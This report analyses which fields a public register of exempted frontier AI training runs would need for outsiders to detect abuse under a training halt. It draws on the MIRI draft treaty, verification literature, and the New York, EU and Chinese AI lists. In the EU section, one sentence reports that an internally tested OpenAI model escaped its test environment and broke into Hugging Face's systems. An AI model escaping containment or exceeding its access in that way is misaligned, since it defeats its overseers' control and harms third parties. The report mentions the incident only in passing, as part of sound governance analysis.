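# Minimum public data for a register of exempted frontier AI training runs

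## Exemptions from a training halt and the purpose of a public register

A training halt is a national or international rule that forbids AI training runs above a set size. No such rule is in force as of December 2026, but researchers and legislators have drafted proposals, and anyone who drafts one has to decide about exceptions. A group of hospitals may want to train a large diagnostic model, or a safety institute may need a large model to experiment on. An exemption is permission for one named training run to exceed the limit, under conditions. A register is the public list of exemptions that an authority has granted. An entry is everything the register publishes about one run, and a field is a single item in an entry, such as the developer's name or the end date.

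Exemptions invite abuse because they let a few developers do what everyone else may not. The authority keeps a confidential file on each exempted run. Other states and civil society see only the public entry and have to judge from it whether the run is what the authority claims. Publishing more helps them judge, but it also helps rival developers and governments.

### Why the limits count operations

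A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The main stage, pre-training, fits the parameters to a very large body of data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

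The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, has drafted a full treaty for a possible halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead the treaty and other states join. They would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before the run. They therefore use a count of training operations as a stand-in, which a developer can estimate in advance. Compliance is also easier to check, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments can find and watch.

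The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training never keeps a chip at its peak speed, and utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Scher and colleagues calculate what 16 of these chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, could do at 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so at 50 per cent utilisation each chip delivers 990 trillion FLOP per second and the 16 together deliver about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 10,000 H100s reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

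FLOP limits become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, so a run of fixed size yields a stronger model every year. The draft deals with this by restricting research into more efficient training and by letting officials change the limits.

### Limits and carveouts in the MIRI draft

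The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, then written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts below the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of that year. The draft sets a separate limit on post-training because of these older models. Developers have released the parameters of many of them and cannot recall them, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and caps it at 10²³ FLOP.

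A FLOP threshold applies equally to a self-driving system and a general-purpose one, whatever their purpose. Article IV(4) of the draft therefore lets the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, authorise "carveouts" for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and others that the agency's Director-General deems safe. A carveout can either allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the agency's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can veto either kind. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives the example of specialised training "for narrow safety or medical purposes".

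Article IV(4) lacks several things that a working system of exemptions would need. It sets no upper limit on the size of a carved-out run and no date on which a carveout lapses, and the only test of safety is the Director-General's judgement. It also covers kinds of activity, whereas an exemption as used here covers one named run. An authority that applied it would still have to set a purpose, an end date and a compute ceiling (the largest number of FLOP that the exemption allows) for each run. The gap is deliberate, since Scher and colleagues leave many details of the agreement to later annexes, but a register could not publish these conditions until someone had set them.

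### Who would learn of a run

Before any run above 10²² FLOP begins, the state with jurisdiction over it must report it to the technical body. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. As worded, these rules also apply to exempted runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour.

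The technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, and Article X(4) forbids it to filter or withhold any of it. Officials from other member states may learn which tests the technical body has run on a model and may receive a summary of the results. The Executive Council can also invite selected states into its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but only the United States and China have a right to see the reports.

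No article in the draft provides for a public entry on a training run, and only two provisions concern the public. A state that takes "Protective Actions", such as sabotage or an airstrike against a forbidden AI project, must publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it targeted. The Director-General may also release detailed information if this seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The draft's register, in Article V(5), lists chips rather than training runs. Each state must declare the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its larger clusters to the technical body and update the list at least every 90 days.

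There are good reasons for confidentiality, since training data can contain health records, trade secrets or classified material, and developers would resist an agreement that exposed their code. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the tension between secrecy and informing the public, and they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. The agency's statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, yet it regularly publishes detailed reports on developments in its field. This precedent supports a register because it shows that an inspectorate can protect confidential information and still publish.

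A public register would add a check even when Washington and Beijing each have full information and a veto. That arrangement is a strong safeguard against one-sided cheating, but a weaker one against a bargain in which each state overlooks the other's doubtful exemptions. Developers in these two states have the most to gain from exemptions, and without a register every other government would have to take the two states' word that the exemptions were justified.

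### The position in December 2026

The MIRI draft remains a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished it under the same title in conference proceedings in July 2026 and repeated that the political will for it did not yet exist. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

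A bill for a domestic halt is before the US Congress. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. In the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time. Casar has since argued for a narrower "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

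The official one-page summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes no exemptions and no register, and neither does the earlier press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. This is weak evidence about the full text, because a one-page summary can easily omit a clause that the bill contains. Roll Call reported that developers would have to submit plans to the new department before development and obtain its approval before public deployment, but submitting a plan to the department would not enter it in a public register. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. His remark concerns the scope of the pause and leaves open whether a specific training run covered by the pause could go ahead.

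The summary also lacks a FLOP limit. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system that shows at least one of six "precursor" characteristics. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Reason objects that today's models already have it by the sponsors' own description. Outsiders could not use a compute ceiling to check compliance with a ban based on traits, so a register under such a ban would have to rely mainly on the results of capability tests.

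### How a developer or government could abuse an exemption

A register should help outsiders to detect at least six abuses:

- The run exceeds its compute ceiling. This takes no new equipment, only more hours on chips that are already at work. The 10,000-chip data centre described above adds another 10²⁴ FLOP every 28 hours.
- The stated purpose is false. A developer obtains an exemption for a medical model and trains a general-purpose one, with medical records as a small part of the data.
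- The run continues past its end date. Lateness matters even if the run stays under its ceiling. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency went on, FLOP held back for two years would buy what nine times as many would have bought at the start. Effective limits on research would shrink that advantage.
- The developer splits one run across several exemptions. Training can stop, save the parameters and resume later. Four runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting from the parameters that the previous one left, amount to a single run of 4 × 10²⁵, and each of the four entries looks compliant.
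- A front company holds the exemption on behalf of a developer that the authority has refused, or of a foreign government. Remote access makes this easier, because the company that holds the exemption, the owner of the chips and the people who direct the training can all be in different places.
- The developer or the authority conceals dangerous capabilities that the model has shown in tests.

Inspectors with access to the code, data and model could catch most abuse of exemptions without a register, but they cannot correct failures by their own authorities. A government that wants its leading company to get ahead can approve a purpose it knows to be false, and the confidentiality of the file then hides the fraud. The register matters most when the authority is careless or complicit.

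A complicit authority would probably publish a false entry, but a false entry is still more useful to outsiders than no entry. It commits the authority to definite claims about a particular developer, place, size and period, which outsiders can compare with what they observe.

### States and civil society

Outsiders differ greatly in what they can observe. States have what arms-control treaties call national technical means, which the draft defines to include satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals, thermal imagery and cyber capabilities. Members would agree not to interfere with one another's use of them. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A member state that suspects a violation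 can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site, but both the United States and China must consent. A small state without satellites may know little beyond what newspapers report.

Civil society, meaning researchers, journalists and campaign groups, works from public sources such as company announcements, planning records, commercial satellite images and released models, and from whatever insiders choose to tell them. The draft gives them no way to request an inspection. But they can publish what they find, whereas an intelligence service that detects an abuse may keep quiet to protect its source, or its government may prefer to use the knowledge in private bargaining.

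The verification value of a field in the register is how much publishing it helps outsiders tell abuse from compliance. Its leakage is what a rival learns from it that the rival could not easily have found out otherwise. An intelligence service probably already knows the address of a very large data centre, so publishing the address leaks little to it, while a journalist may have no other place to start. Publishing training code would let outside experts examine almost everything about a run, but it would also reveal the developer's methods to competitors. An authority cannot show a field to journalists and hide it from foreign governments, so it has to weigh verification value against leakage for every field it publishes.

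## How outsiders check an entry, with a worked example

An entry is a set of claims by the authority, and outsiders can test it in three ways.

The internal check compares the fields of one entry with each other. A site of known size can perform only so many FLOP in a given period, and outsiders can compare that maximum with the compute ceiling. This requires only arithmetic, so it needs no special expertise.

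The external check compares the entry with evidence that the authority does not control, such as satellite images, company accounts or an employee's testimony.

In the record check, an outsider compares the entry with its earlier versions and with the rest of the register. This can show that the authority has moved an end date, or that two entries list the same chips for the same weeks. The check works only if the register keeps old versions when the authority changes an entry.

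An entry for an honest run may still fail a check, so how much a failure should count depends on how often such entries fail.

### How far a discrepancy should raise suspicion

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules. The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change that confidence. It is the probability of the observation if someone is abusing the exemption, divided by its probability if the run is compliant. A ratio of 10 means the observation is ten times as probable under abuse, a ratio of 1 means it is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 means it is evidence of compliance.

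Suppose an outsider thinks, before reading an entry, that there is a 5 per cent chance of abuse, which is odds of 1 to 19. The outsider then finds a discrepancy with a likelihood ratio of 10. By Bayes's rule, the new odds are the old odds times the ratio, or 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 per cent.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 exempted runs are abusive, and a discrepancy appears in 60 per cent of abusive runs and 6 per cent of compliant ones. Outsiders will find it in 30 abusive runs and 57 compliant ones. Finding it therefore raises the probability of abuse sevenfold, from 5 to about 34 per cent, but the run is still almost twice as likely to be compliant. Most of these discrepancies are false alarms because there are so many more compliant runs. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were abusive, there would be about 6 true alarms and 59 false ones, and the same discrepancy would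 raise the probability of abuse to just 9 per cent.

A second discrepancy with a ratio of 10 would raise the chance that the run is abusive from 34 per cent to 84 per cent, if the two discrepancies are independent. Often they are not. For example, two newspaper articles that rely on the same satellite image count as one observation. The absence of a discrepancy is also evidence. In the first example, a run that does not show the discrepancy has a 2.2 per cent chance of being abusive, down from 5 per cent.

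These numbers are invented. No real ones exist because there has not yet been a halt for anyone to violate. Outsiders can still rank observations by how many honest projects would produce them.

The likelihood ratio also makes verification value more precise. A field has high verification value if publishing it lets outsiders make observations with ratios far from 1, and if abuse would often produce such observations. For example, a data centre might still be drawing full power in June. Without an end date for the run, that reading is not evidence either way. If the entry gives an end date in April and says that the site serves only this run, the reading is much more probable under abuse than under compliance.

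A suspicion of 34 per cent justifies a question but hardly a sanction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check one another's large AI projects, proposes escalating responses to ambiguous findings: a request for clarification, then focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Most outsiders can only request clarification, but they can do so in public, and the authority's answer or silence gives them new evidence.

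### Monitoring that reveals too much

Leakage limits what a register can contain. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the same kind of problem has prevented most arms control. In their model of two hostile states, one may arm in secret, and the other watches and may respond with war or its own arms build-up. If the first state admits inspectors or reports information, the second is more likely to catch it cheating but also learns things that would help it in a war.

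For a deal to be possible, monitoring must therefore be strong enough to deter secret arming but reveal so little that the watching state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If the least monitoring that deters cheating is more than the arming state can safely allow, no deal is possible. In the model, the two states could always agree if monitoring revealed only whether the arming state was complying.

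Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could easily count. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch quickly to military production and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain resisted such inspections for fear of exposing how few weapons and supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then realised that it could not accept the same at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles became possible after negotiators designed narrower checks. One was a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A good register field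 would likewise show whether a training run qualifies for its exemption without revealing sensitive details.

Iraq is the clearest warning for people who read registers. Even after he had suspended his weapons programmes, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the security office that guarded him, because the United States was supporting plots against him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. They assigned it too high a likelihood ratio, since a ruler with no weapons but a well-founded fear of a coup would have behaved the same way. A developer that refuses to answer questions about its data centre may likewise be protecting trade secrets.

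The three periods are important because they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety, not at random, so we can't infer from them how often the trade-off blocks agreements in general. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say in a note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished despite complying.

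Anyone can read a register, including states outside the agreement, whereas inspectors report to a few governments. But a register contains far less than inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease this trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state complies. This fails if one side thinks the third party is biased or infiltrated, which is when a public entry is most useful.

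Publishing some fields reveals little because rivals already know their contents. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, most or all leading AI companies in the United States and China probably understand the industry's general technical measures well, so publishing them is unlikely to change who is ahead. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish facts about who owns computing clusters from facts about how they are used. Facts about use include model parameters and algorithms, which a competitor could exploit directly. Ownership data could at worst help an enemy choose targets, a risk the United States and the Soviet Union accepted when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. A rival can also combine fields, so a whole entry may reveal more than its fields would separately.

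### An invented entry

Suppose that a halt bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and that the register contains this entry for a fictional company:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Developer | Alder Diagnostics |
| Purpose | A model that detects disease in medical scans |
| Site | A named data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Compute ceiling | 10²⁵ FLOP |
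| Dates | 1 March to 29 April 2028 (60 days) |

The internal check starts with the site. At 990 trillion FLOP per second each, the chips have a combined peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 60 days contain about 5.2 million seconds. The result depends heavily on utilisation:

| Utilisation | FLOP in 60 days | Days to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 58 |
| 40 per cent | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 29 |
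| 50 per cent | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 23 |
| 90 per cent | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

At 40 per cent, the site can do about twice what the exemption allows, so it reaches the ceiling with 31 days left. An outsider can ask what the chips will do in that time.

The gap could have several innocent explanations. Alder may be using only part of the site, since 4,900 of the chips would reach the ceiling in 60 days at the same utilisation. The dates may include time for loading data, recovering from crashes and testing the model, or Alder's software may be inefficient. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the workload, hardware and software, although training commonly achieves about 50 per cent. Many honest projects would show the same gap, so its likelihood ratio is probably not much above 1. Outsiders could rule out the first explanation if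 the entry also gave the number of chips assigned to the run. The arithmetic can also err in the other direction. Peak performance doubles in 8-bit mode, so the site could reach the ceiling in about 15 days if the halt counts 8-bit operations like any others.

An outsider can also ask why a model whose purpose is reading scans needs a ceiling more than three times the compute that went into DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model. Baker and colleagues call this kind of test a sanity check and give the example of a major AI company that claims to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. Alder might reply that three-dimensional scans contain far more data than text does, or that the authority allowed a wide margin. Doctors and machine-learning researchers could judge that reply better than most governments could.

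Outsiders can use the developer's name to check whether it could afford the run. At the 2025 price given earlier, 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. Renting them for 60 days at $2 per chip-hour, a rate that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, would cost about $29 million. If Alder's accounts show annual revenue of $3 million, somebody else is paying. That may be a developer whose own application failed, but it may also be a charity, a health ministry or an investor.

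Outsiders can use the location to find the building in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a site of this size draws about 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. An image showing cooling equipment for 30 megawatts would suggest that the site holds many more chips than the entry declares. However, the owner might have built the extra cooling for a future expansion, and images cannot show what the chips are computing.

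The dates and the ceiling are more useful when outsiders can compare them with other entries. Suppose two more entries list the same site for the same 60 days, each with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP. If all three runs used their full allowance, every chip would have to average about 58 per cent utilisation for the full 60 days. This is possible but better than most training achieves, so an outsider can ask whether some of the work is happening at an undeclared site. If all three entries also list Alder and describe similar models, they may be one large run split into three. But a hospital group with three separate diagnostic projects would have much the same entries, and only the model files or the training records could distinguish the two cases.

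*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) divides checks on exported chips into those on location, user and use, which correspond to the register's site, developer and purpose fields. A compute ceiling adds a limit on quantity, so the internal check also involves a calculation.

### The consistent cheat

A competent cheat can publish an entry that passes every check. For example, if Alder plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could persuade a complicit authority to declare 4,900 chips instead of 10,000, and the fields would then agree with one another.

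The lie removes one discrepancy but creates another, because the building still has cooling for 10,000 chips. Alder could explain the surplus by inventing another customer for the rest of the site, but it would need a customer willing to confirm the story. It could declare the full site and a longer period, but it would have to explain why it worked slowly. Each false statement has to fit the evidence already available from satellite images, suppliers, landlords and tax offices. Baker and colleagues make the same point about data centres hidden underwater to escape satellites, noting that few companies know how to build them and that those companies' employees might talk.

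Employees are the most important check on an entry. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, 85 of them core contributors. A run like Alder's would have fewer, but an engineer who knows that it used all 10,000 chips could discover that the public entry is false just by reading it. Under the confidential system that Baker and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to invite the engineer to a private session and show them the relevant declaration. Neither method works well if a small, loyal group does the training, and Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know about a run.

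Two kinds of abuse can get past these checks. The first is declaring a false purpose. If Alder trains a general-purpose model within the declared limits, the developer, site, ceiling and dates are all true, and no photograph or invoice contradicts the entry. The second is extra training at a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites as large as Alder's, or even ten times larger. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator looks for the weakest check, so the chance of catching abuse is roughly the chance of catching its best-hidden form. By that standard a register is a weak safeguard, but it does block the easy routes and push cheats towards methods that need more money, skill and accomplices. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, gives the general rule that self-reporting cannot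 replace external verification.

### Confidential declarations and checkable claims

Baker and colleagues' *Six Layers of Verification* starts from declarations far more detailed than a register entry. Organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips would submit model parameters, training data, code and records of chip use. The verifier would examine these with secure hardware that runs agreed tests and releases very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail. The six layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance without the others.

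The verifier would have to establish four things, and public entries help with them to very different degrees:

- **The declared run took place as described.** Inspectors can rerun parts of the training, while outsiders can judge only whether the description is plausible.
- **The run has the required properties.** Inspectors can examine the data and test the model for dangerous abilities. Outsiders depend on whatever results the authority publishes.
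- **Known clusters did no undeclared work.** Outsiders can calculate a site's spare capacity, but only inspectors can find out how the owner used it.
- **No hidden clusters exist.** A register of exempted runs contributes almost nothing here.

The Alder site has 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days. Baker and colleagues calculate the chip-hours that a run accounts for by dividing its declared operations by the operations a chip could do in an hour at the assumed utilisation. At 40 per cent, 10²⁵ FLOP account for 7.0 million chip-hours and leave 7.4 million unexplained. Outsiders cannot account for the rest from the public data, but inspectors can ask for the other workloads and verify them one by one until the total adds up. Inspectors would assume a high utilisation to stop an efficient cheat from hiding extra computation, so an honest but inefficient developer may struggle to account for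 all its hours. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns ways to confirm declared uses and detect undeclared ones.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, open sources and sanity checks only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. Most outsiders rely mainly on these tools, so a public entry cannot replace a confidential declaration. But the confidential system's chip-based and sensor-based layers still need substantial research before they can resist a capable state, and its conclusions are only as trustworthy as the verifier who announces them.

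As a compromise, the register could publish verified claims in place of raw facts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) examines how the US and China could turn broad goals for AI governance into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three approaches to verifying such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a firm that works on verification, gives as an example the claim that certain hardware is running finished models and not training new ones.

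For Alder, such a claim might be that the run used no more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This reveals less than the exact total would, and a proof that anyone could check would convince even people who distrust the authority. If the only support is an inspector's signature, outsiders have to trust the inspector. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Until outsiders can check such proofs themselves, they need at least some fields, such as the site and dates, that they can compare with other evidence.

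## Developer and resulting model: public AI lists in New York, the European Union and China

An outsider checking an entry like Alder's would probably start with the developer's name, since it leads to company accounts, staff and owners. Three governments have legislated for public lists of AI developers or their products. These lists serve ordinary regulation rather than a halt, but they show how much officials were willing to publish and what outsiders could do with it.

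| | New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Law in force, no list apparent | Lists appear every few months |
| What the list names | Companies | Models | Services and applications |
| Who or what belongs on it | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
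| Published fields | Company names and perhaps addresses and owners | Not specified | Province, model name, filing organisation, date |
| What an outsider could detect | A known developer that has not filed | A known model that is missing | A public service that is missing |

None of the three has a field for a training run.

### Companies in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers only general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating such a model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list every name the developer does business under, its main address and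 New York offices, its owners, and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the filed information changes materially.

A private company must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the past five years, including people whose shares are in someone else's name. The five-year period makes it harder to hide an owner by transferring the shares just before filing. Twenty investors with 4.9 per cent each could still own almost all of the company without being listed. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50 per cent or more, so a foreign state fund with 40 per cent would not appear.

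The state office that receives the statements must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The law excludes only the contacts, so the office could publish the owners too, but a list of company names alone would also seem to comply. Outsiders could find out from a list with owners that a foreign government is behind a listed company, but from names alone they could notice little more than the absence of a famous developer. Alder would not appear on the list, since its ceiling is a tenth of the threshold and its model is not general-purpose.

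The penalties are small for companies of this size. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of $500 million. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A separate rule requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended use and summaries of risk assessments, and the developer may redact trade secrets. Together with the list, these reports would connect companies to their released models, but a model used only internally would have no report.

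### Models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for a public list of models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criterion for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models it was not notified about. Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and intellectual property. It does not specify what the list must say about each model, so the names might be enough.

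The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, although it has much of the information it would need. Its AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The office must therefore have had a working idea of which providers had such models. More than 30 providers received a request, but the Commission did not release all their names, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

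The delay may be partly due to the Commission's priorities. An internal Commission document postponed work on the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). This need not hold up a list of models that providers themselves have notified to the Commission. The list could be long, since Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that he expected tens of models to pass the compute threshold within months.

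If a well-known model were missing from a published list, outsiders could not tell whether the provider had failed to notify the Commission, the Commission had accepted that the model was an exception, or officials had withheld its name as a trade secret.

The list could also miss models that a developer keeps to itself. The privacy professionals' association IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's article reports that in the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still testing the model internally and did not plan to release it, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied.

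### Services in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes the only one of the three lists that outsiders can already use at scale. Providers of generative AI services file with the regulator, and makers of applications that call a filed model register separately. The regulator had recorded 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It added 48 services and 46 applications in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, which brings the totals to 868 and 530.

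The regulator also tells providers to display the model's name and filing number on their products. Users of a Chinese chatbot can therefore look for its model in the list, and if it is missing, the service has probably not been filed. But only services "with social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" have to file, so a model for internal research can stay off the list however large it is. The list also doesn't show who owns the filing organisation or what compute it used.

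### Who is behind the company

A company name alone is weak evidence because anyone can found a company in a few days. Suppose Alder Diagnostics is three months old, belongs to a holding company, rents its chips and is paid by a defence ministry. "Alder Diagnostics" would be a true entry in the developer field, but outsiders would learn almost nothing from it. It would help to add fields for the company's founding date, owner, chip supplier and source of funding.

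Listing each developer's parent company lets outsiders group entries. If three subsidiaries of one firm each hold an exemption for 10²⁵ FLOP, outsiders can add up the ceilings and ask whether the runs are separate. They can also see whether a developer that the authority has refused is trying again under another name. This works only if the field gives the ultimate parent, because a developer could hide the link by inserting another holding company. Even then, the field shows only ownership, and a lender or chip supplier with no shares in the developer may still have a contract that entitles it to the finished model.

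The state that granted an exemption is accountable for it. If the register names that state, outsiders can compare how much extra compute each government has allowed and ask why a company based in one country obtained its exemption in another, where officials may be laxer. Naming the state reveals almost no confidential information.

The operator of the computers is often a different company from the developer, with its own staff, invoices and reputation to protect. In *Part III* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are security processors built into AI chips that can prove what the chips have computed, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also call for a registry of chips. They argue that governments can punish a violation only if they know who controls the devices involved, and they propose random visits to check that the registered owner still has them. The same reasoning applies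 to an exempted run, because a government can still question the operator if Alder disappears after breaking its conditions.

A government customer is a ministry or agency that pays for the run or will receive the model. If the customer is a defence ministry, outsiders have good reason to doubt that the purpose is purely medical. If the customer belongs to the government that granted the exemption, the authority has a conflict of interest. This field has the highest leakage of the four, since it can reveal a military or intelligence project. Governments would resist naming the agency, but an entry could give only the country and the fact that a government is the customer. That would be enough to prompt questions without describing the project.

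### Matching released models to entries

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to connect models with training runs. A company whose chips have the security processors could prove, when it releases a model, how much compute and data it used and which tests it ran. If it also proved what nearly all the other large workloads in the data centre were, observers could check that every publicly available model corresponds to a reported run. If they all do, a large unreported run probably did not take place.

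A register could use this test even without the special chips. The authority would give each exempted run an identifier, and developers would have to cite it in the documentation of every model the run produced. If a new model clearly needed more compute than the halt allows and its documentation cites no registered run, that is evidence of an undeclared run. China's filing numbers suggest that the paperwork is manageable for hundreds of products, though they identify services rather than runs.

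Outsiders would first have to decide which models need an entry. Dozens of models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP before any halt, so the authority should publish a list of them when the halt begins. Otherwise, developers could pass off new models as old ones. For later models, outsiders have to estimate the compute. This is easier if the developer has released the parameters, because their number gives a rough idea of the size of the run. If users can reach the model only over the internet, outsiders can judge only by its abilities, speed and price, which gets harder every year as algorithms improve.

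A different article of the EU AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the data behind each general-purpose model. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Irish research group AIAL compared these summaries with the models on the market. AIAL found some summaries only by accident, on help pages far from the model's other documentation. Google had published one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published one for each model. OpenAI had a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell whether the law required a second one, because Sol might be a version of Luna. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which AIAL could find a summary.

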